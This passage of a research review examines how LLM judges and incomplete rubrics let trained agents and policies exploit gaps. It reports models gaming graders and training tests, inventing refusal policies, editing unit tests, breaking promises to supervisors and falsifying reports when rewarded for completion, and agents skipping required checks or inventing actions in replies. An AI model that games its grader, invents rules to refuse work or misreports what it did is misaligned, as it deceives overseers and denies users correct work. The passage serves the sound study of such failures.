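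For comparison, Mohammadi also wrote a conventional program with eight rules, which acts as a perfectly literal grader. It caught every fault of four types but none of the wrong tool calls or invented promises, because no rule covered them. A ninth rule, added later, required the exact sequence of calls and caught all 50 wrong tool calls without flagging a correct run. But when a language model replaced the script as the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other eight. In 25 of those, the agent had escalated the case more than once, which is clumsy but does little harm.

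### Why a high detection rate can mean nothing

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. Mohammadi also measured paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with its clean parent:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}(\tau_i) - \hat{y}(\tau_i^{0})\right)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a faulty run, $\tau_i^0$ is its clean parent, and $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if not. If a judge flags 8 of 10 faulty runs and 3 of their 10 parents, its recall is 80% and its paired discrimination is +0.50. A value of +1 means the judge flagged every faulty run and no parents, and 0 means it flagged the two groups equally often.

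Mohammadi compared two judges built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. One received only the request and the reply, and assessed whether the reply resolved the request. The other received every step and checked each one against the company's procedure.

| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool call | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
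| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge could not detect improper refunds or wrong tool calls, because the replies were identical to those of the clean parents. Its recall was still about twice as high for improper refunds because of the mix of requests. It flagged 23 of 34 correct refunds but only 10 of 66 correct escalations. Improper refunds, which involve a skipped check or a wrong amount, can occur only where a refund is due, while wrong tool calls can occur on any request.

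The last row is also misleading. The reply-only judge flagged 50% of the runs with invented promises and the step-checking judge flagged 18%, but the two were about equally poor at telling these runs from their parent runs.

The experiment cannot show whether a fault's consequences affected how often the reply-only judge flagged it. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missed escalation and 45% of the rest, which suggests that consequences mattered. But the paired figures for the two groups, +0.39 and +0.05, come entirely from early stops and invented promises, the two faults that change the reply. Each group contains only one of these faults, so the difference could come from the faults themselves rather than their consequences.

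The reply-only judge's recall was also unstable. On the first four faults, it fell from 34–76% to 20–26% after an update to the software that ran the model, though the model and prompt had not changed. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

The 8-billion-parameter judge flagged nearly every run, but it correctly named the step containing the fault in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. The steps it named evidently carried some information about the faults that was missing from its verdicts.

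Paired discrimination also reflects what matters in training better than recall does, because under GRPO a deduction applied equally to faulty and correct attempts cancels out.

### Crossing what the judge sees with what it is asked

The two judges differed in both their input and their instructions, so either could explain the step-checking judge's advantage. In October 2026, after publishing predictions for the main comparisons, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of input and instructions with the 14-billion-parameter model. The runs now included the clean parents of all 300 faults.

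The judge was instructed to assess the reply and to report a fault only if the reply itself had a problem, such as leaving the request unresolved or contradicting itself.

| What the judge saw | What it was asked | Correct runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 23% | 0 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
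| Every step | Assess the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Telling a judge to check steps it could not see had no effect. The −0.01 is one verdict out of 200 that changed even though the input was the same. When the judge could see every step and was told to check them, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of their parents.

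The third row is the important one for unlisted harms because the judge could see every step, but its instructions gave it no reason to mention a fault that did not show in the reply. It still flagged 138 of the 200 faults and none of their parents. These were all 100 improper refunds (the skipped checks and wrong amounts), 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tool calls. Mohammadi had not planned this breakdown by type in advance.

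In 75 of the 100 refunds, the judge did not need to go beyond its question to find a fault. The agent had refunded the full price although a restocking fee applied, but its reply stated the smaller, correct amount, so a judge that could see the payment could tell that the reply was false. In the other 25, the customer was due the full price and got it, and the reply was accurate. The judge flagged all 25, although the agent's only fault was not checking eligibility first, as in the refund example at the start.

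Those 25 cases are the best evidence here that a judge asked about the result can object to how the agent reached it. Together with the invented arguments and the wrong tool calls, they make up 125 faults that affected neither the outcome nor the reply. The judge flagged 63 of the 125, about half.

The judge seems to have been selective. A refund without a check may be unjustified even if the amount is right, whereas looking up an order twice has no consequences. Perhaps the judge considered only the first relevant to "a correct and complete resolution". That would be encouraging, since a judge that reports only consequential faults is more useful than one that reports everything. But the pattern is based on four types of fault, and the experiment was not designed to compare how serious they were.

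### The rules were in the prompt

In all four versions, the prompt included the company's procedure, which required the agent to confirm eligibility before moving any money. It also included a list of fault types, one of which had refunding without confirming eligibility as its example. On the answer form, the judge was to name the step that went wrong and pick a fault from the list. The question did not cover the skipped check, but the judge had the rule and a place on the form to report the violation.

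The list described the redundant order lookup as precisely as the skipped checks, but the judge mostly let the lookup pass, so the descriptions cannot fully explain the judge's behavior. They may still explain why it flagged the skipped checks at all. Mohammadi did not try a closer test of unlisted harm, which would remove only the procedure and the fault list from the prompt.

The set-up does resemble one realistic situation. Developers often put company rules in the agent's instructions, and a judge given those instructions along with the trajectory would have the rules even if its rubric covered only the reply. Mohammadi's result suggests that such a judge might object to a serious violation. It is much weaker evidence about judges that have to infer the rule.

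The judge also gave one verdict on the whole run, so the experiment did not test per-criterion scoring. Its results still make it more plausible that a skipped check could change the verdict on a broadly worded criterion, such as "the agent resolved the request correctly".

Faults that arise naturally may be harder to catch than inserted ones. When Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model play the agent on 60 requests, the automatic checks found faults in 13 runs, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution, which never happened in the inserted early stops. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 but also flagged 18 of the 47 runs in which the checks found no faults.

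These results come from one small model at one simulated desk. A stronger judge might report more of the faults its question doesn't cover, or it might follow the narrow instruction more strictly and report fewer.

### A listed fault that the judge missed

The judges did badly on invented promises, although the prompt covered them twice. The procedure required the agent to assert only what its observations supported, and the fault list included unsupported claims. The step-checking judge still passed 41 of the 50 runs whose reply contained an invented promise.

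The judge mostly recognized just one of the four false statements the program drew on. It caught the one about a 10-euro voucher in all 8 runs, but caught the other three, about a replacement, a courier and a cancelled subscription, once in 42 runs. The average detection rate of 18% is therefore of little use for predicting how the judge would handle a fifth statement.

In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps and concluded with 92% confidence that the agent had followed the procedure. A keyword search of its explanations found that the judge discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 misses, and that in at least 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. In those cases the judge had evidently read the sentence but not compared it with the record.

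Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from the same judge, but this tripled the cost without helping. The vote caught 8 of the 50 promises, and in 32 of the 42 misses, all three answers missed the promise. No combination in the October experiment did well either, with paired discrimination between +0.14 and +0.26.

GPT-5 did flag many misstatements in the study by Cao and colleagues, where it answered specific questions about accuracy, so the weakness may be specific to Mohammadi's smaller model. Mohammadi's result still shows that a judge can detect one listed fault perfectly while missing nearly every case of another listed in the same prompt.

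### Asking directly about side effects

A side effect is a change that the task did not ask for. If judges reliably recognize side effects when asked about them, they might also notice them unprompted. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs for *AGENTREWARDBENCH* in which agents used websites for shopping, forums and office work. Experts reviewed each run and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had repeated actions without making progress, and whether it had taken "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects", such as buying several irrelevant products when the user wanted one. The researchers then asked language-model judges the same questions.

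They scored the answers by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the flagged runs that really had side effects, and recall is the share of the runs with side effects that the judge flagged. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The published figures imply that the experts found side effects in only 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. A judge that flagged every run would therefore have 6.5% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 12.2%. The last column below is calculated from the same figures.

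| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Runs without side effects that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every run | 6.5% | 100% | 12.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.9% | 79.2% | 12.7% | about 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.2% | 70.8% | 13.0% | about 64% |
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 91.7% | 14.2% | about 77% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.0% | 55.6% | 15.4% | about 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.0% | 34.7% | 20.0% | about 15% |

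GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the runs with side effects and 64% of those without, so it did little better than chance at telling them apart. If a developer had used it to penalize side effects in training, about 13 of every 14 penalties would have fallen on runs that the experts considered free of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at telling them apart, but it missed two thirds of the side effects, and six of every seven of its flags were still wrong.

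In the same answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified repetitive behavior with 83% precision and 95% recall, so the judges were not simply bad at reading trajectories. But repetition was far more common, and high precision is easier to reach for a behavior that the experts found in about half of the runs. Repetition is also visible in the list of actions, whereas recognizing a side effect requires the judge to know what an action did and whether the user would have wanted it.

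The question's wording may have made matters worse, because almost any unnecessary click "could" lead to a side effect. A judge that took the question literally would flag many harmless runs. Lù and colleagues measured agreement between experts only on success, where two annotators gave the same answer 89.3% of the time, so it is unclear how well experts would have agreed on side effects.

The judges also had limited evidence. They saw the agent's actions, its stated reasoning, and a description or screenshot of the last page, but a purchase made halfway through may not show on that page. GPT-4o mini's F1 was no lower when the researchers withheld the last page. Judges also tended to accept the agent's own account. In one task, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal only added it to the cart, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it. A judge that relies this heavily on the agent's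 account would probably also overlook a side effect the agent never mentioned.

Letting the judge inspect the environment might help. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that judges with access to search, files and databases scored 0.13 higher in F1 on average than judges that only read the record. However, *AJ-Bench* measured how well judges recognized task success, not side effects.

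### Newer judges on the same question

In November 2026, Subramanian (2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev*) gave 292 of the same runs to much newer models than the judges in the 2025 study. On side effects, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached an F1 of 34.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 30.0%, and GPT-5.6 reached 29.3% without reasoning and 26.7% with it. These scores are clearly better than the roughly 12% that flagging every run would again have given. On repetition, all of the new judges scored between 84% and 90%.

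Only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects, so one extra detection raises recall by about five percentage points, and the differences between these four results mean very little. Subramanian reports only F1 for side effects, and judges that behave quite differently can have the same F1. A judge would score 30% if it flagged 21 runs and was right about 6 of them, or if it flagged 61 and was right about 12. The first judge would miss 13 of the 19 runs with side effects and wrongly flag 15 others, while the second would miss only 7 but wrongly flag 49.

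It is hard to tell how much of the improvement over 2025 is due to better models. The retest used a smaller selection of runs, left out those with uncertain labels, gave the judges no screenshots and shortened both the agent's reasoning and the final page. Some side effects may not have been visible in the material the judges received.

Subramanian also tested Jev, the classifier from Rao and Callison-Burch's study, and other models of its kind. Jev scored 35.3%, slightly above all the language models, and the lowest reported score was 6.5%. A small model called Kev-4B never put the probability of a side effect above 42.5%, so it flagged nothing at the usual cutoff of 50%.

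### From a direct question to no question

Asking a judge directly about side effects makes its work easier, because the question draws attention to them, establishes that they count and provides a place to report them. A judge whose rubric omits side effects has none of this help, so if it performs poorly with the question, there is little reason to expect it to do well without it. Mohammadi's experiment is consistent with this for the faults that left the reply unchanged. When the judge could see every step, replacing the instruction to check the steps with one to assess the reply made it lose 62 of 200 detections.

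The inference is not conclusive, though. Most of the judges in the 2025 study failed by flagging too much, and a judge not asked about side effects might mention only the glaring ones. That would fit the behavior of Mohammadi's judge, which reported every refund made without a check but few redundant lookups. The web-agent studies do not separate serious side effects from trivial ones, so a judge with a low F1 could still be good at noticing serious ones, such as an agent buying the wrong laptop.

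Comparing the two lines of research also suggests that written rules matter a great deal. Mohammadi's step-checking judge was an older and smaller model than any of the language models in Subramanian's main comparison, yet it caught every improper refund when given a procedure to check against. The web-agent judges had to decide for themselves which actions were unnecessary. But the support desk is also far simpler than a real website, and the studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap comes from the rules.

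Some developers tell the judge to ignore how the agent got its result. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. They tell their own judge to consider whether the agent achieved the main objective, "not the path taken", and not to count extra actions after the task is complete against success unless those actions undo the task. If an agent set the alarm that the user wanted and then deleted another one, a judge that followed these instructions would have to call the run a success.

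These instructions work well for measuring task completion. The judge agreed with human annotators on up to 90.9% of the runs, depending on the model behind it. But Wang and colleagues also used its verdicts as the reward for training a phone agent with GRPO, where the same instructions would leave most side effects unpunished. They also tested a version of the judge from the 2025 web-agent study. That judge still answered its question about side effects, but they used only its answer about success. Their annotation form had a field for side effects, but the published labels cover only success and failure, so readers cannot tell how many of the runs the judges approved had caused damage.

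## What does a model learn from a rubric that omits its faults?

The best evidence on how an incomplete rubric affects a policy comes from medical and scientific answers, not from agents. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on such rubrics, then had the same three judges compare it with the original model, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred one model when they had the rubric and the other when they didn't.

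### One policy, two training judges and a panel

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which makes far fewer mistakes when it applies criteria.

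A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded saved copies of the policy during training but never supplied reward. The panel let the researchers distinguish the training judge's mistakes from problems with the rubric. If the panel and the training judge score the same responses differently under the same rubric, the difference must come from the judges. If the panel prefers one response with the rubric and the other without it, the training judge's mistakes cannot explain the reversal, and the rubric is the more likely cause.

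### Credit that the panel would not give

To measure the first problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared copies of the policy saved 25 training steps apart. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit, and calculated how many of these the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

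If the policy gains credit on ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the share of the policy's new credit that was for things the panel thought it had not done rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In the medical run, the judge's own scores kept climbing, while the panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In the medical runs with the weak judge, it rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

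The judges' most common mistake, at about a third of 53,447 cases, was to accept a response that met only half of a two-part requirement, such as giving a drug's dose but not how often to take it. Judges also credited claims that a response had only implied, or accepted a response that was on the right topic but never made the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

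The panel may not be more accurate than the strong judge. Medical experts had labeled about 3,200 response-criterion pairs, and the researchers checked each model's verdicts against those labels. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the strong judge scored 80.2, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge scored 76.3. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been deserved.

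Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at around the time the panel's score peaked, even though the judge's own scores showed no sign of a problem.

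The measure can show that a weak judge has stopped being useful, but it is poorly suited to finding omissions in the rubric because it compares the policy with a version of itself that is trying to satisfy the same rubric. With the strong judge, the gap between the two kept shrinking until the end of training. The medical run looked good by this measure, even though the second problem was clearest in that run.

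### Winning with the rubric and losing without it

When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the strong-judge medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel had a clear favorite both times. The medical policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the reverse happened on only 8.

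The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

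All three panel members gave the trained model higher marks for completeness and lower marks for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the strong-judge science policy, which came closest to matching the original model, won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

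The judges in the "rubric-free" comparison did have instructions, and these covered the faults that the training rubrics mostly left out. The judges were told to rate each of the qualities in the table before giving an overall rating, to count false claims and fabricated references, and to score a response that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one.

The experiment therefore shows that strong judges can recognize false and padded medical answers when asked about them, but not that they would penalize such answers without being asked. During training, the judge scored each criterion separately, so it could not deduct points for a false claim that no criterion covered.

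### Points for including things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two broad types. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria concern faults, for example "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria". This second type also includes criteria that require the judge to check that the answer is true.

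| Type of criterion | Share of total weight | Met by the original model | Met by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

(The remaining 1.1% fit neither type.)

The faults had little effect on the reward. With the changes multiplied by the weights, the trained model gained about 13.4 points out of 100 on presence-based criteria and lost about 0.2 on absence-based criteria. If it had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost about 4.4 points compared with the original model, only a third of its gain on presence-based criteria.

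The category that improved most with training was disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. The original model met 25.6% of the criteria in this category, and the trained model met 60.4%. But when a judge rated safety without the rubric, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original. A model can evidently learn to add safety language without giving answers that a judge considers safer.

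The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800 and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. To see whether this was connected to the rubric, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, which controlled for differences in difficulty between prompts. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met, so the higher-scoring answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

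An omission could plausibly do damage in this way. A presence-based criterion can require a particular correct statement, and nearly half of the weight was on criteria of that kind. But a false sentence elsewhere in the answer doesn't lower the score, so a policy that is unsure which facts the rubric rewards scores best by including as many as it can.

### Does the imbalance explain the decline?

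The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and they did not retrain the policy on rubrics that give faults more weight. The decline could also come from the way the formula adds up easy points, the explanation *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* favors.

HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria. The two kinds of judging agreed on 58.5% of prompts with these rubrics, compared with 27.8% with the training-style rubrics. This fits the idea that a rubric with more criteria about faults tracks overall quality better.

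Overall quality also declined less on HealthBench, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, so they cannot have improved its answers. The prompts probably account for some of the difference, since the answers to them grew by only 1.7 times.

HealthBench scores can also hide the problem. The strong-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubrics.

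Because of the cost, each combination of subject and judge had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. All the preferences given without the rubric came from language models. The medical and science experts checked verdicts on single criteria, not which of two whole answers was better, and a judge that has just received instructions about padding might penalize a long answer more than a patient would.

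The study also measured only faults of quality, not injury. The safety rating barely changed, and on HealthBench prompts it rose by 0.03. An agent that deletes a stranger's files is a different case, because the deletion may be unrelated to how many criteria the agent satisfies.

### When the judge is the one at fault

Other studies of training with judges report similar failures, but most of them are about judge error. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before they score are harder to exploit. They used GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong training judge, as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores counted as correct. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained policies on the smaller judges' rewards, and had the gold-standard judge grade the results.

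Policies trained with non-reasoning judges scored higher and higher with those judges, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold-standard judge did not prevent this. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the gold-standard judge too, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the high scores were misleading.

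One model, built on the small Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse requests. It made up a usage policy to fit the user's request, claimed that the request broke it, and added an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues used, GPT-4.1, as the judge, preferred this model's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed it above much stronger models.

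This was judge error, because the judge missed a fault that its instructions covered. The researchers had told it to value precise instruction-following, helpfulness and accuracy, and an invented reason for refusing to write a story fails on all three. They had also added a rule against responses designed to win high scores, because early tests had produced some.

The result also weakens the case for a common safeguard, checking a policy with a stronger judge than the one that trained it, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Here, a policy trained on a small judge's scores also fooled two larger ones. Testing the judges on fixed responses would not have given much warning either. After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard about equally well on such a test, and they differed only once policies began to optimize against them. Judges that seem to notice unlisted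 harms in fixed examples could also fail to penalize them once a policy optimizes against those judges.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested four judges and two policies on factual questions, where the judges' errors can be checked against a correct answer. At the judges' default threshold for accepting an answer, training taught the policies between 7 and 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions, because the judges had rewarded those answers. A stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the policies then withheld between 20 and 44 answers they knew per 100 new questions. When one judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, so a panel of judges may offer less protection than its size suggests.

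### A planted error

In most training runs, researchers cannot tell which quirk of the judge a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a quirk themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha b$$

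A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if it finds a chosen feature in the response and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The researchers trained the policy on the combined score and tracked its two parts separately.

The experiments tested each feature on two sets of tasks, one in instruction following and one in medicine. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its combined score kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

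CHERRL is deliberately set up as a case of judge error. It also cannot detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures quality by the ordinary rubric score. An answer full of faults the rubric doesn't list could therefore get a high "clean" score.

CHERRL's results on timing may still be relevant to omissions. The policies began to exploit the bonus between step 68 and step 478, and they tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training first reinforces such a feature along with the success it accompanies. If so, a harmful shortcut that often appears in successful runs could spread earlier than one that appears mostly in failed runs. Paying refunds without a check might spread early, because an agent that skips the check still completes the task. However, CHERRL rewarded its features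 directly, whereas a rubric that omits a harm merely fails to penalize it.

In the two runs without exploitation, the policy never adopted blessings in instruction following or the fixed format in medicine, perhaps because it rarely produced them there. A gap in a rubric may likewise do no damage for a long time if the policy never produces the behavior the gap would allow.

### Search systems built around the judge

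Developers can build a judge's preferences into a policy, so that it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this happens in document retrieval. Researchers use language-model judges to rank search systems, and they also build the same kind of judge into those systems to reorder documents or filter training data. Some systems generate answers from "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain, and judges may grade answers by looking for nuggets too. According to the essay, an evaluation stops being meaningful once systems learn to imitate its judge.

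This overlap could hide either problem. If the system and the judge both overrate confident-sounding documents, the judge's mistake goes unnoticed. If a system includes every expected nugget but surrounds them with false statements, a nugget-counting judge can apply its criteria perfectly and still give full marks, because the criteria don't cover false statements. The second case resembles the medical answers that earned points for facts but lost none for errors.

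### Policies that follow the grader's preferences

All these policies learned behavior that happened to score well. A policy might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and test for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They use "grader" to mean any automated process that scores a model, including unit tests and language-model judges.

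Reward-seeking is hard to detect from a model's behavior. If the grader rewards honesty and the developers want honesty, a model that tries to satisfy either one will be honest. Højmark and colleagues therefore led the model to believe that the grader rewarded the opposite of what the developers wanted.

They did this by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that described a fictional world. In one version, the grader rewarded one way of writing code and users preferred another. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it. If $f$ is one coding style, the result is the difference between the copies:

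$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers the alternative}$$

The other party always prefers the opposite of what the grader prefers. Without this detail, a model might assume that users share the grader's taste and change its style to please them. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. If one copy uses $f$ in 80% of its programs when the grader likes $f$, and the other uses it in 30% when the grader dislikes it, the gap is 50 points.

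The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's model o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more at later stages, whichever party the grader was set against. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less across the stages. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

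A second experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task completed by any means.

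| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. The pattern also appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. The average grader gap on a coding-style choice rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it for the model based on GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the first model in particular seems to have learned something broader than how to edit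 unit tests.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on millions of words about graders could also change a model in other ways. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. The o3 released to the public also went through safety training that these versions lacked, so the figures do not describe it.

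### Why omissions matter more to a reward-seeking policy

Two support agents might both check eligibility before paying refunds, one out of habit and the other because it expects the grader to look for the check. If the rubric has no criterion for the check, the first agent's habit may last for some time, since training gives it no reason to stop. The second agent has a reason to stop as soon as it works out that the check doesn't raise its score. It could apply the same reasoning to rules that never came up in training, such as one against revealing a customer's address.

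For the second agent, a missing criterion works almost like permission to commit the fault. Anything that helps the agent infer what the rubric contains, such as a pattern in its rewards, also helps it infer what it can neglect without penalty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) warns that such an agent can pursue what looks correct over what is correct when its grader is imperfect, and that more training against bad behavior may only change its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

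A judge that sometimes penalizes unlisted harms would give this agent a reason to avoid them, but only where the agent expects the judge to notice. If the judge reads only the final reply, the agent could satisfy it by not mentioning the skipped check.

This argument goes beyond what the experiment tested, because the documents always gave the grader a definite preference and none described a grader that ignored honesty. The closest comparison is the late version of o3 before it read any of the documents, when it broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewarded completion. It kept its promise most of the time only after reading the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership preferred a completed task in those same documents.

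## Can a rubric be revised to catch what it missed?

When a policy exploits a gap in its rubric, developers can use its outputs to find the gap. *CARE* counts a response as reward hacking if its quality is well below that of a reference response with a similar rubric score. Developers should then rewrite any criterion that has a loophole, or add a new one if no criterion covers the fault.

In the refund example, a developer could tighten a broad criterion such as "the agent resolved the request correctly" to say that the agent must first confirm eligibility. A rubric that lists only the refund, the message and the closed ticket has no such criterion to tighten, so the developer would have to add one. Several methods are designed to revise rubrics automatically, but not all of them can add a missing criterion.

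### One extra criterion for every rubric

The easiest approach is to write one general criterion and add it to every rubric. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the researchers had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer responses that scored well. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added a "universal requirement" to every checklist. The requirement is that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and that its tone suit the context.

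The universal requirement has the maximum weight of 100, but its effect depends on the total weight of the other items on the checklist. One checklist, for translating a sentence into Spanish, had two other items weighted 100 each, so a response that failed the universal requirement would lose a third of the possible score. Another, for a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, had five other items with a total weight of 420, so the same failure would lose 19%. The trained policy improved on all five benchmarks, but none of the main comparisons omits the universal requirement, so its contribution is unknown.

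Other developers add negative criteria. *AdvancedIF* (2025) presents a pipeline for training models to follow complex instructions, which generates rubrics, trains a judge to apply them and then trains the policy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that this pipeline appends a fixed set of negative criteria for known failure modes, and point out that someone has to write them. A fixed list of past failures does not cover new ones.

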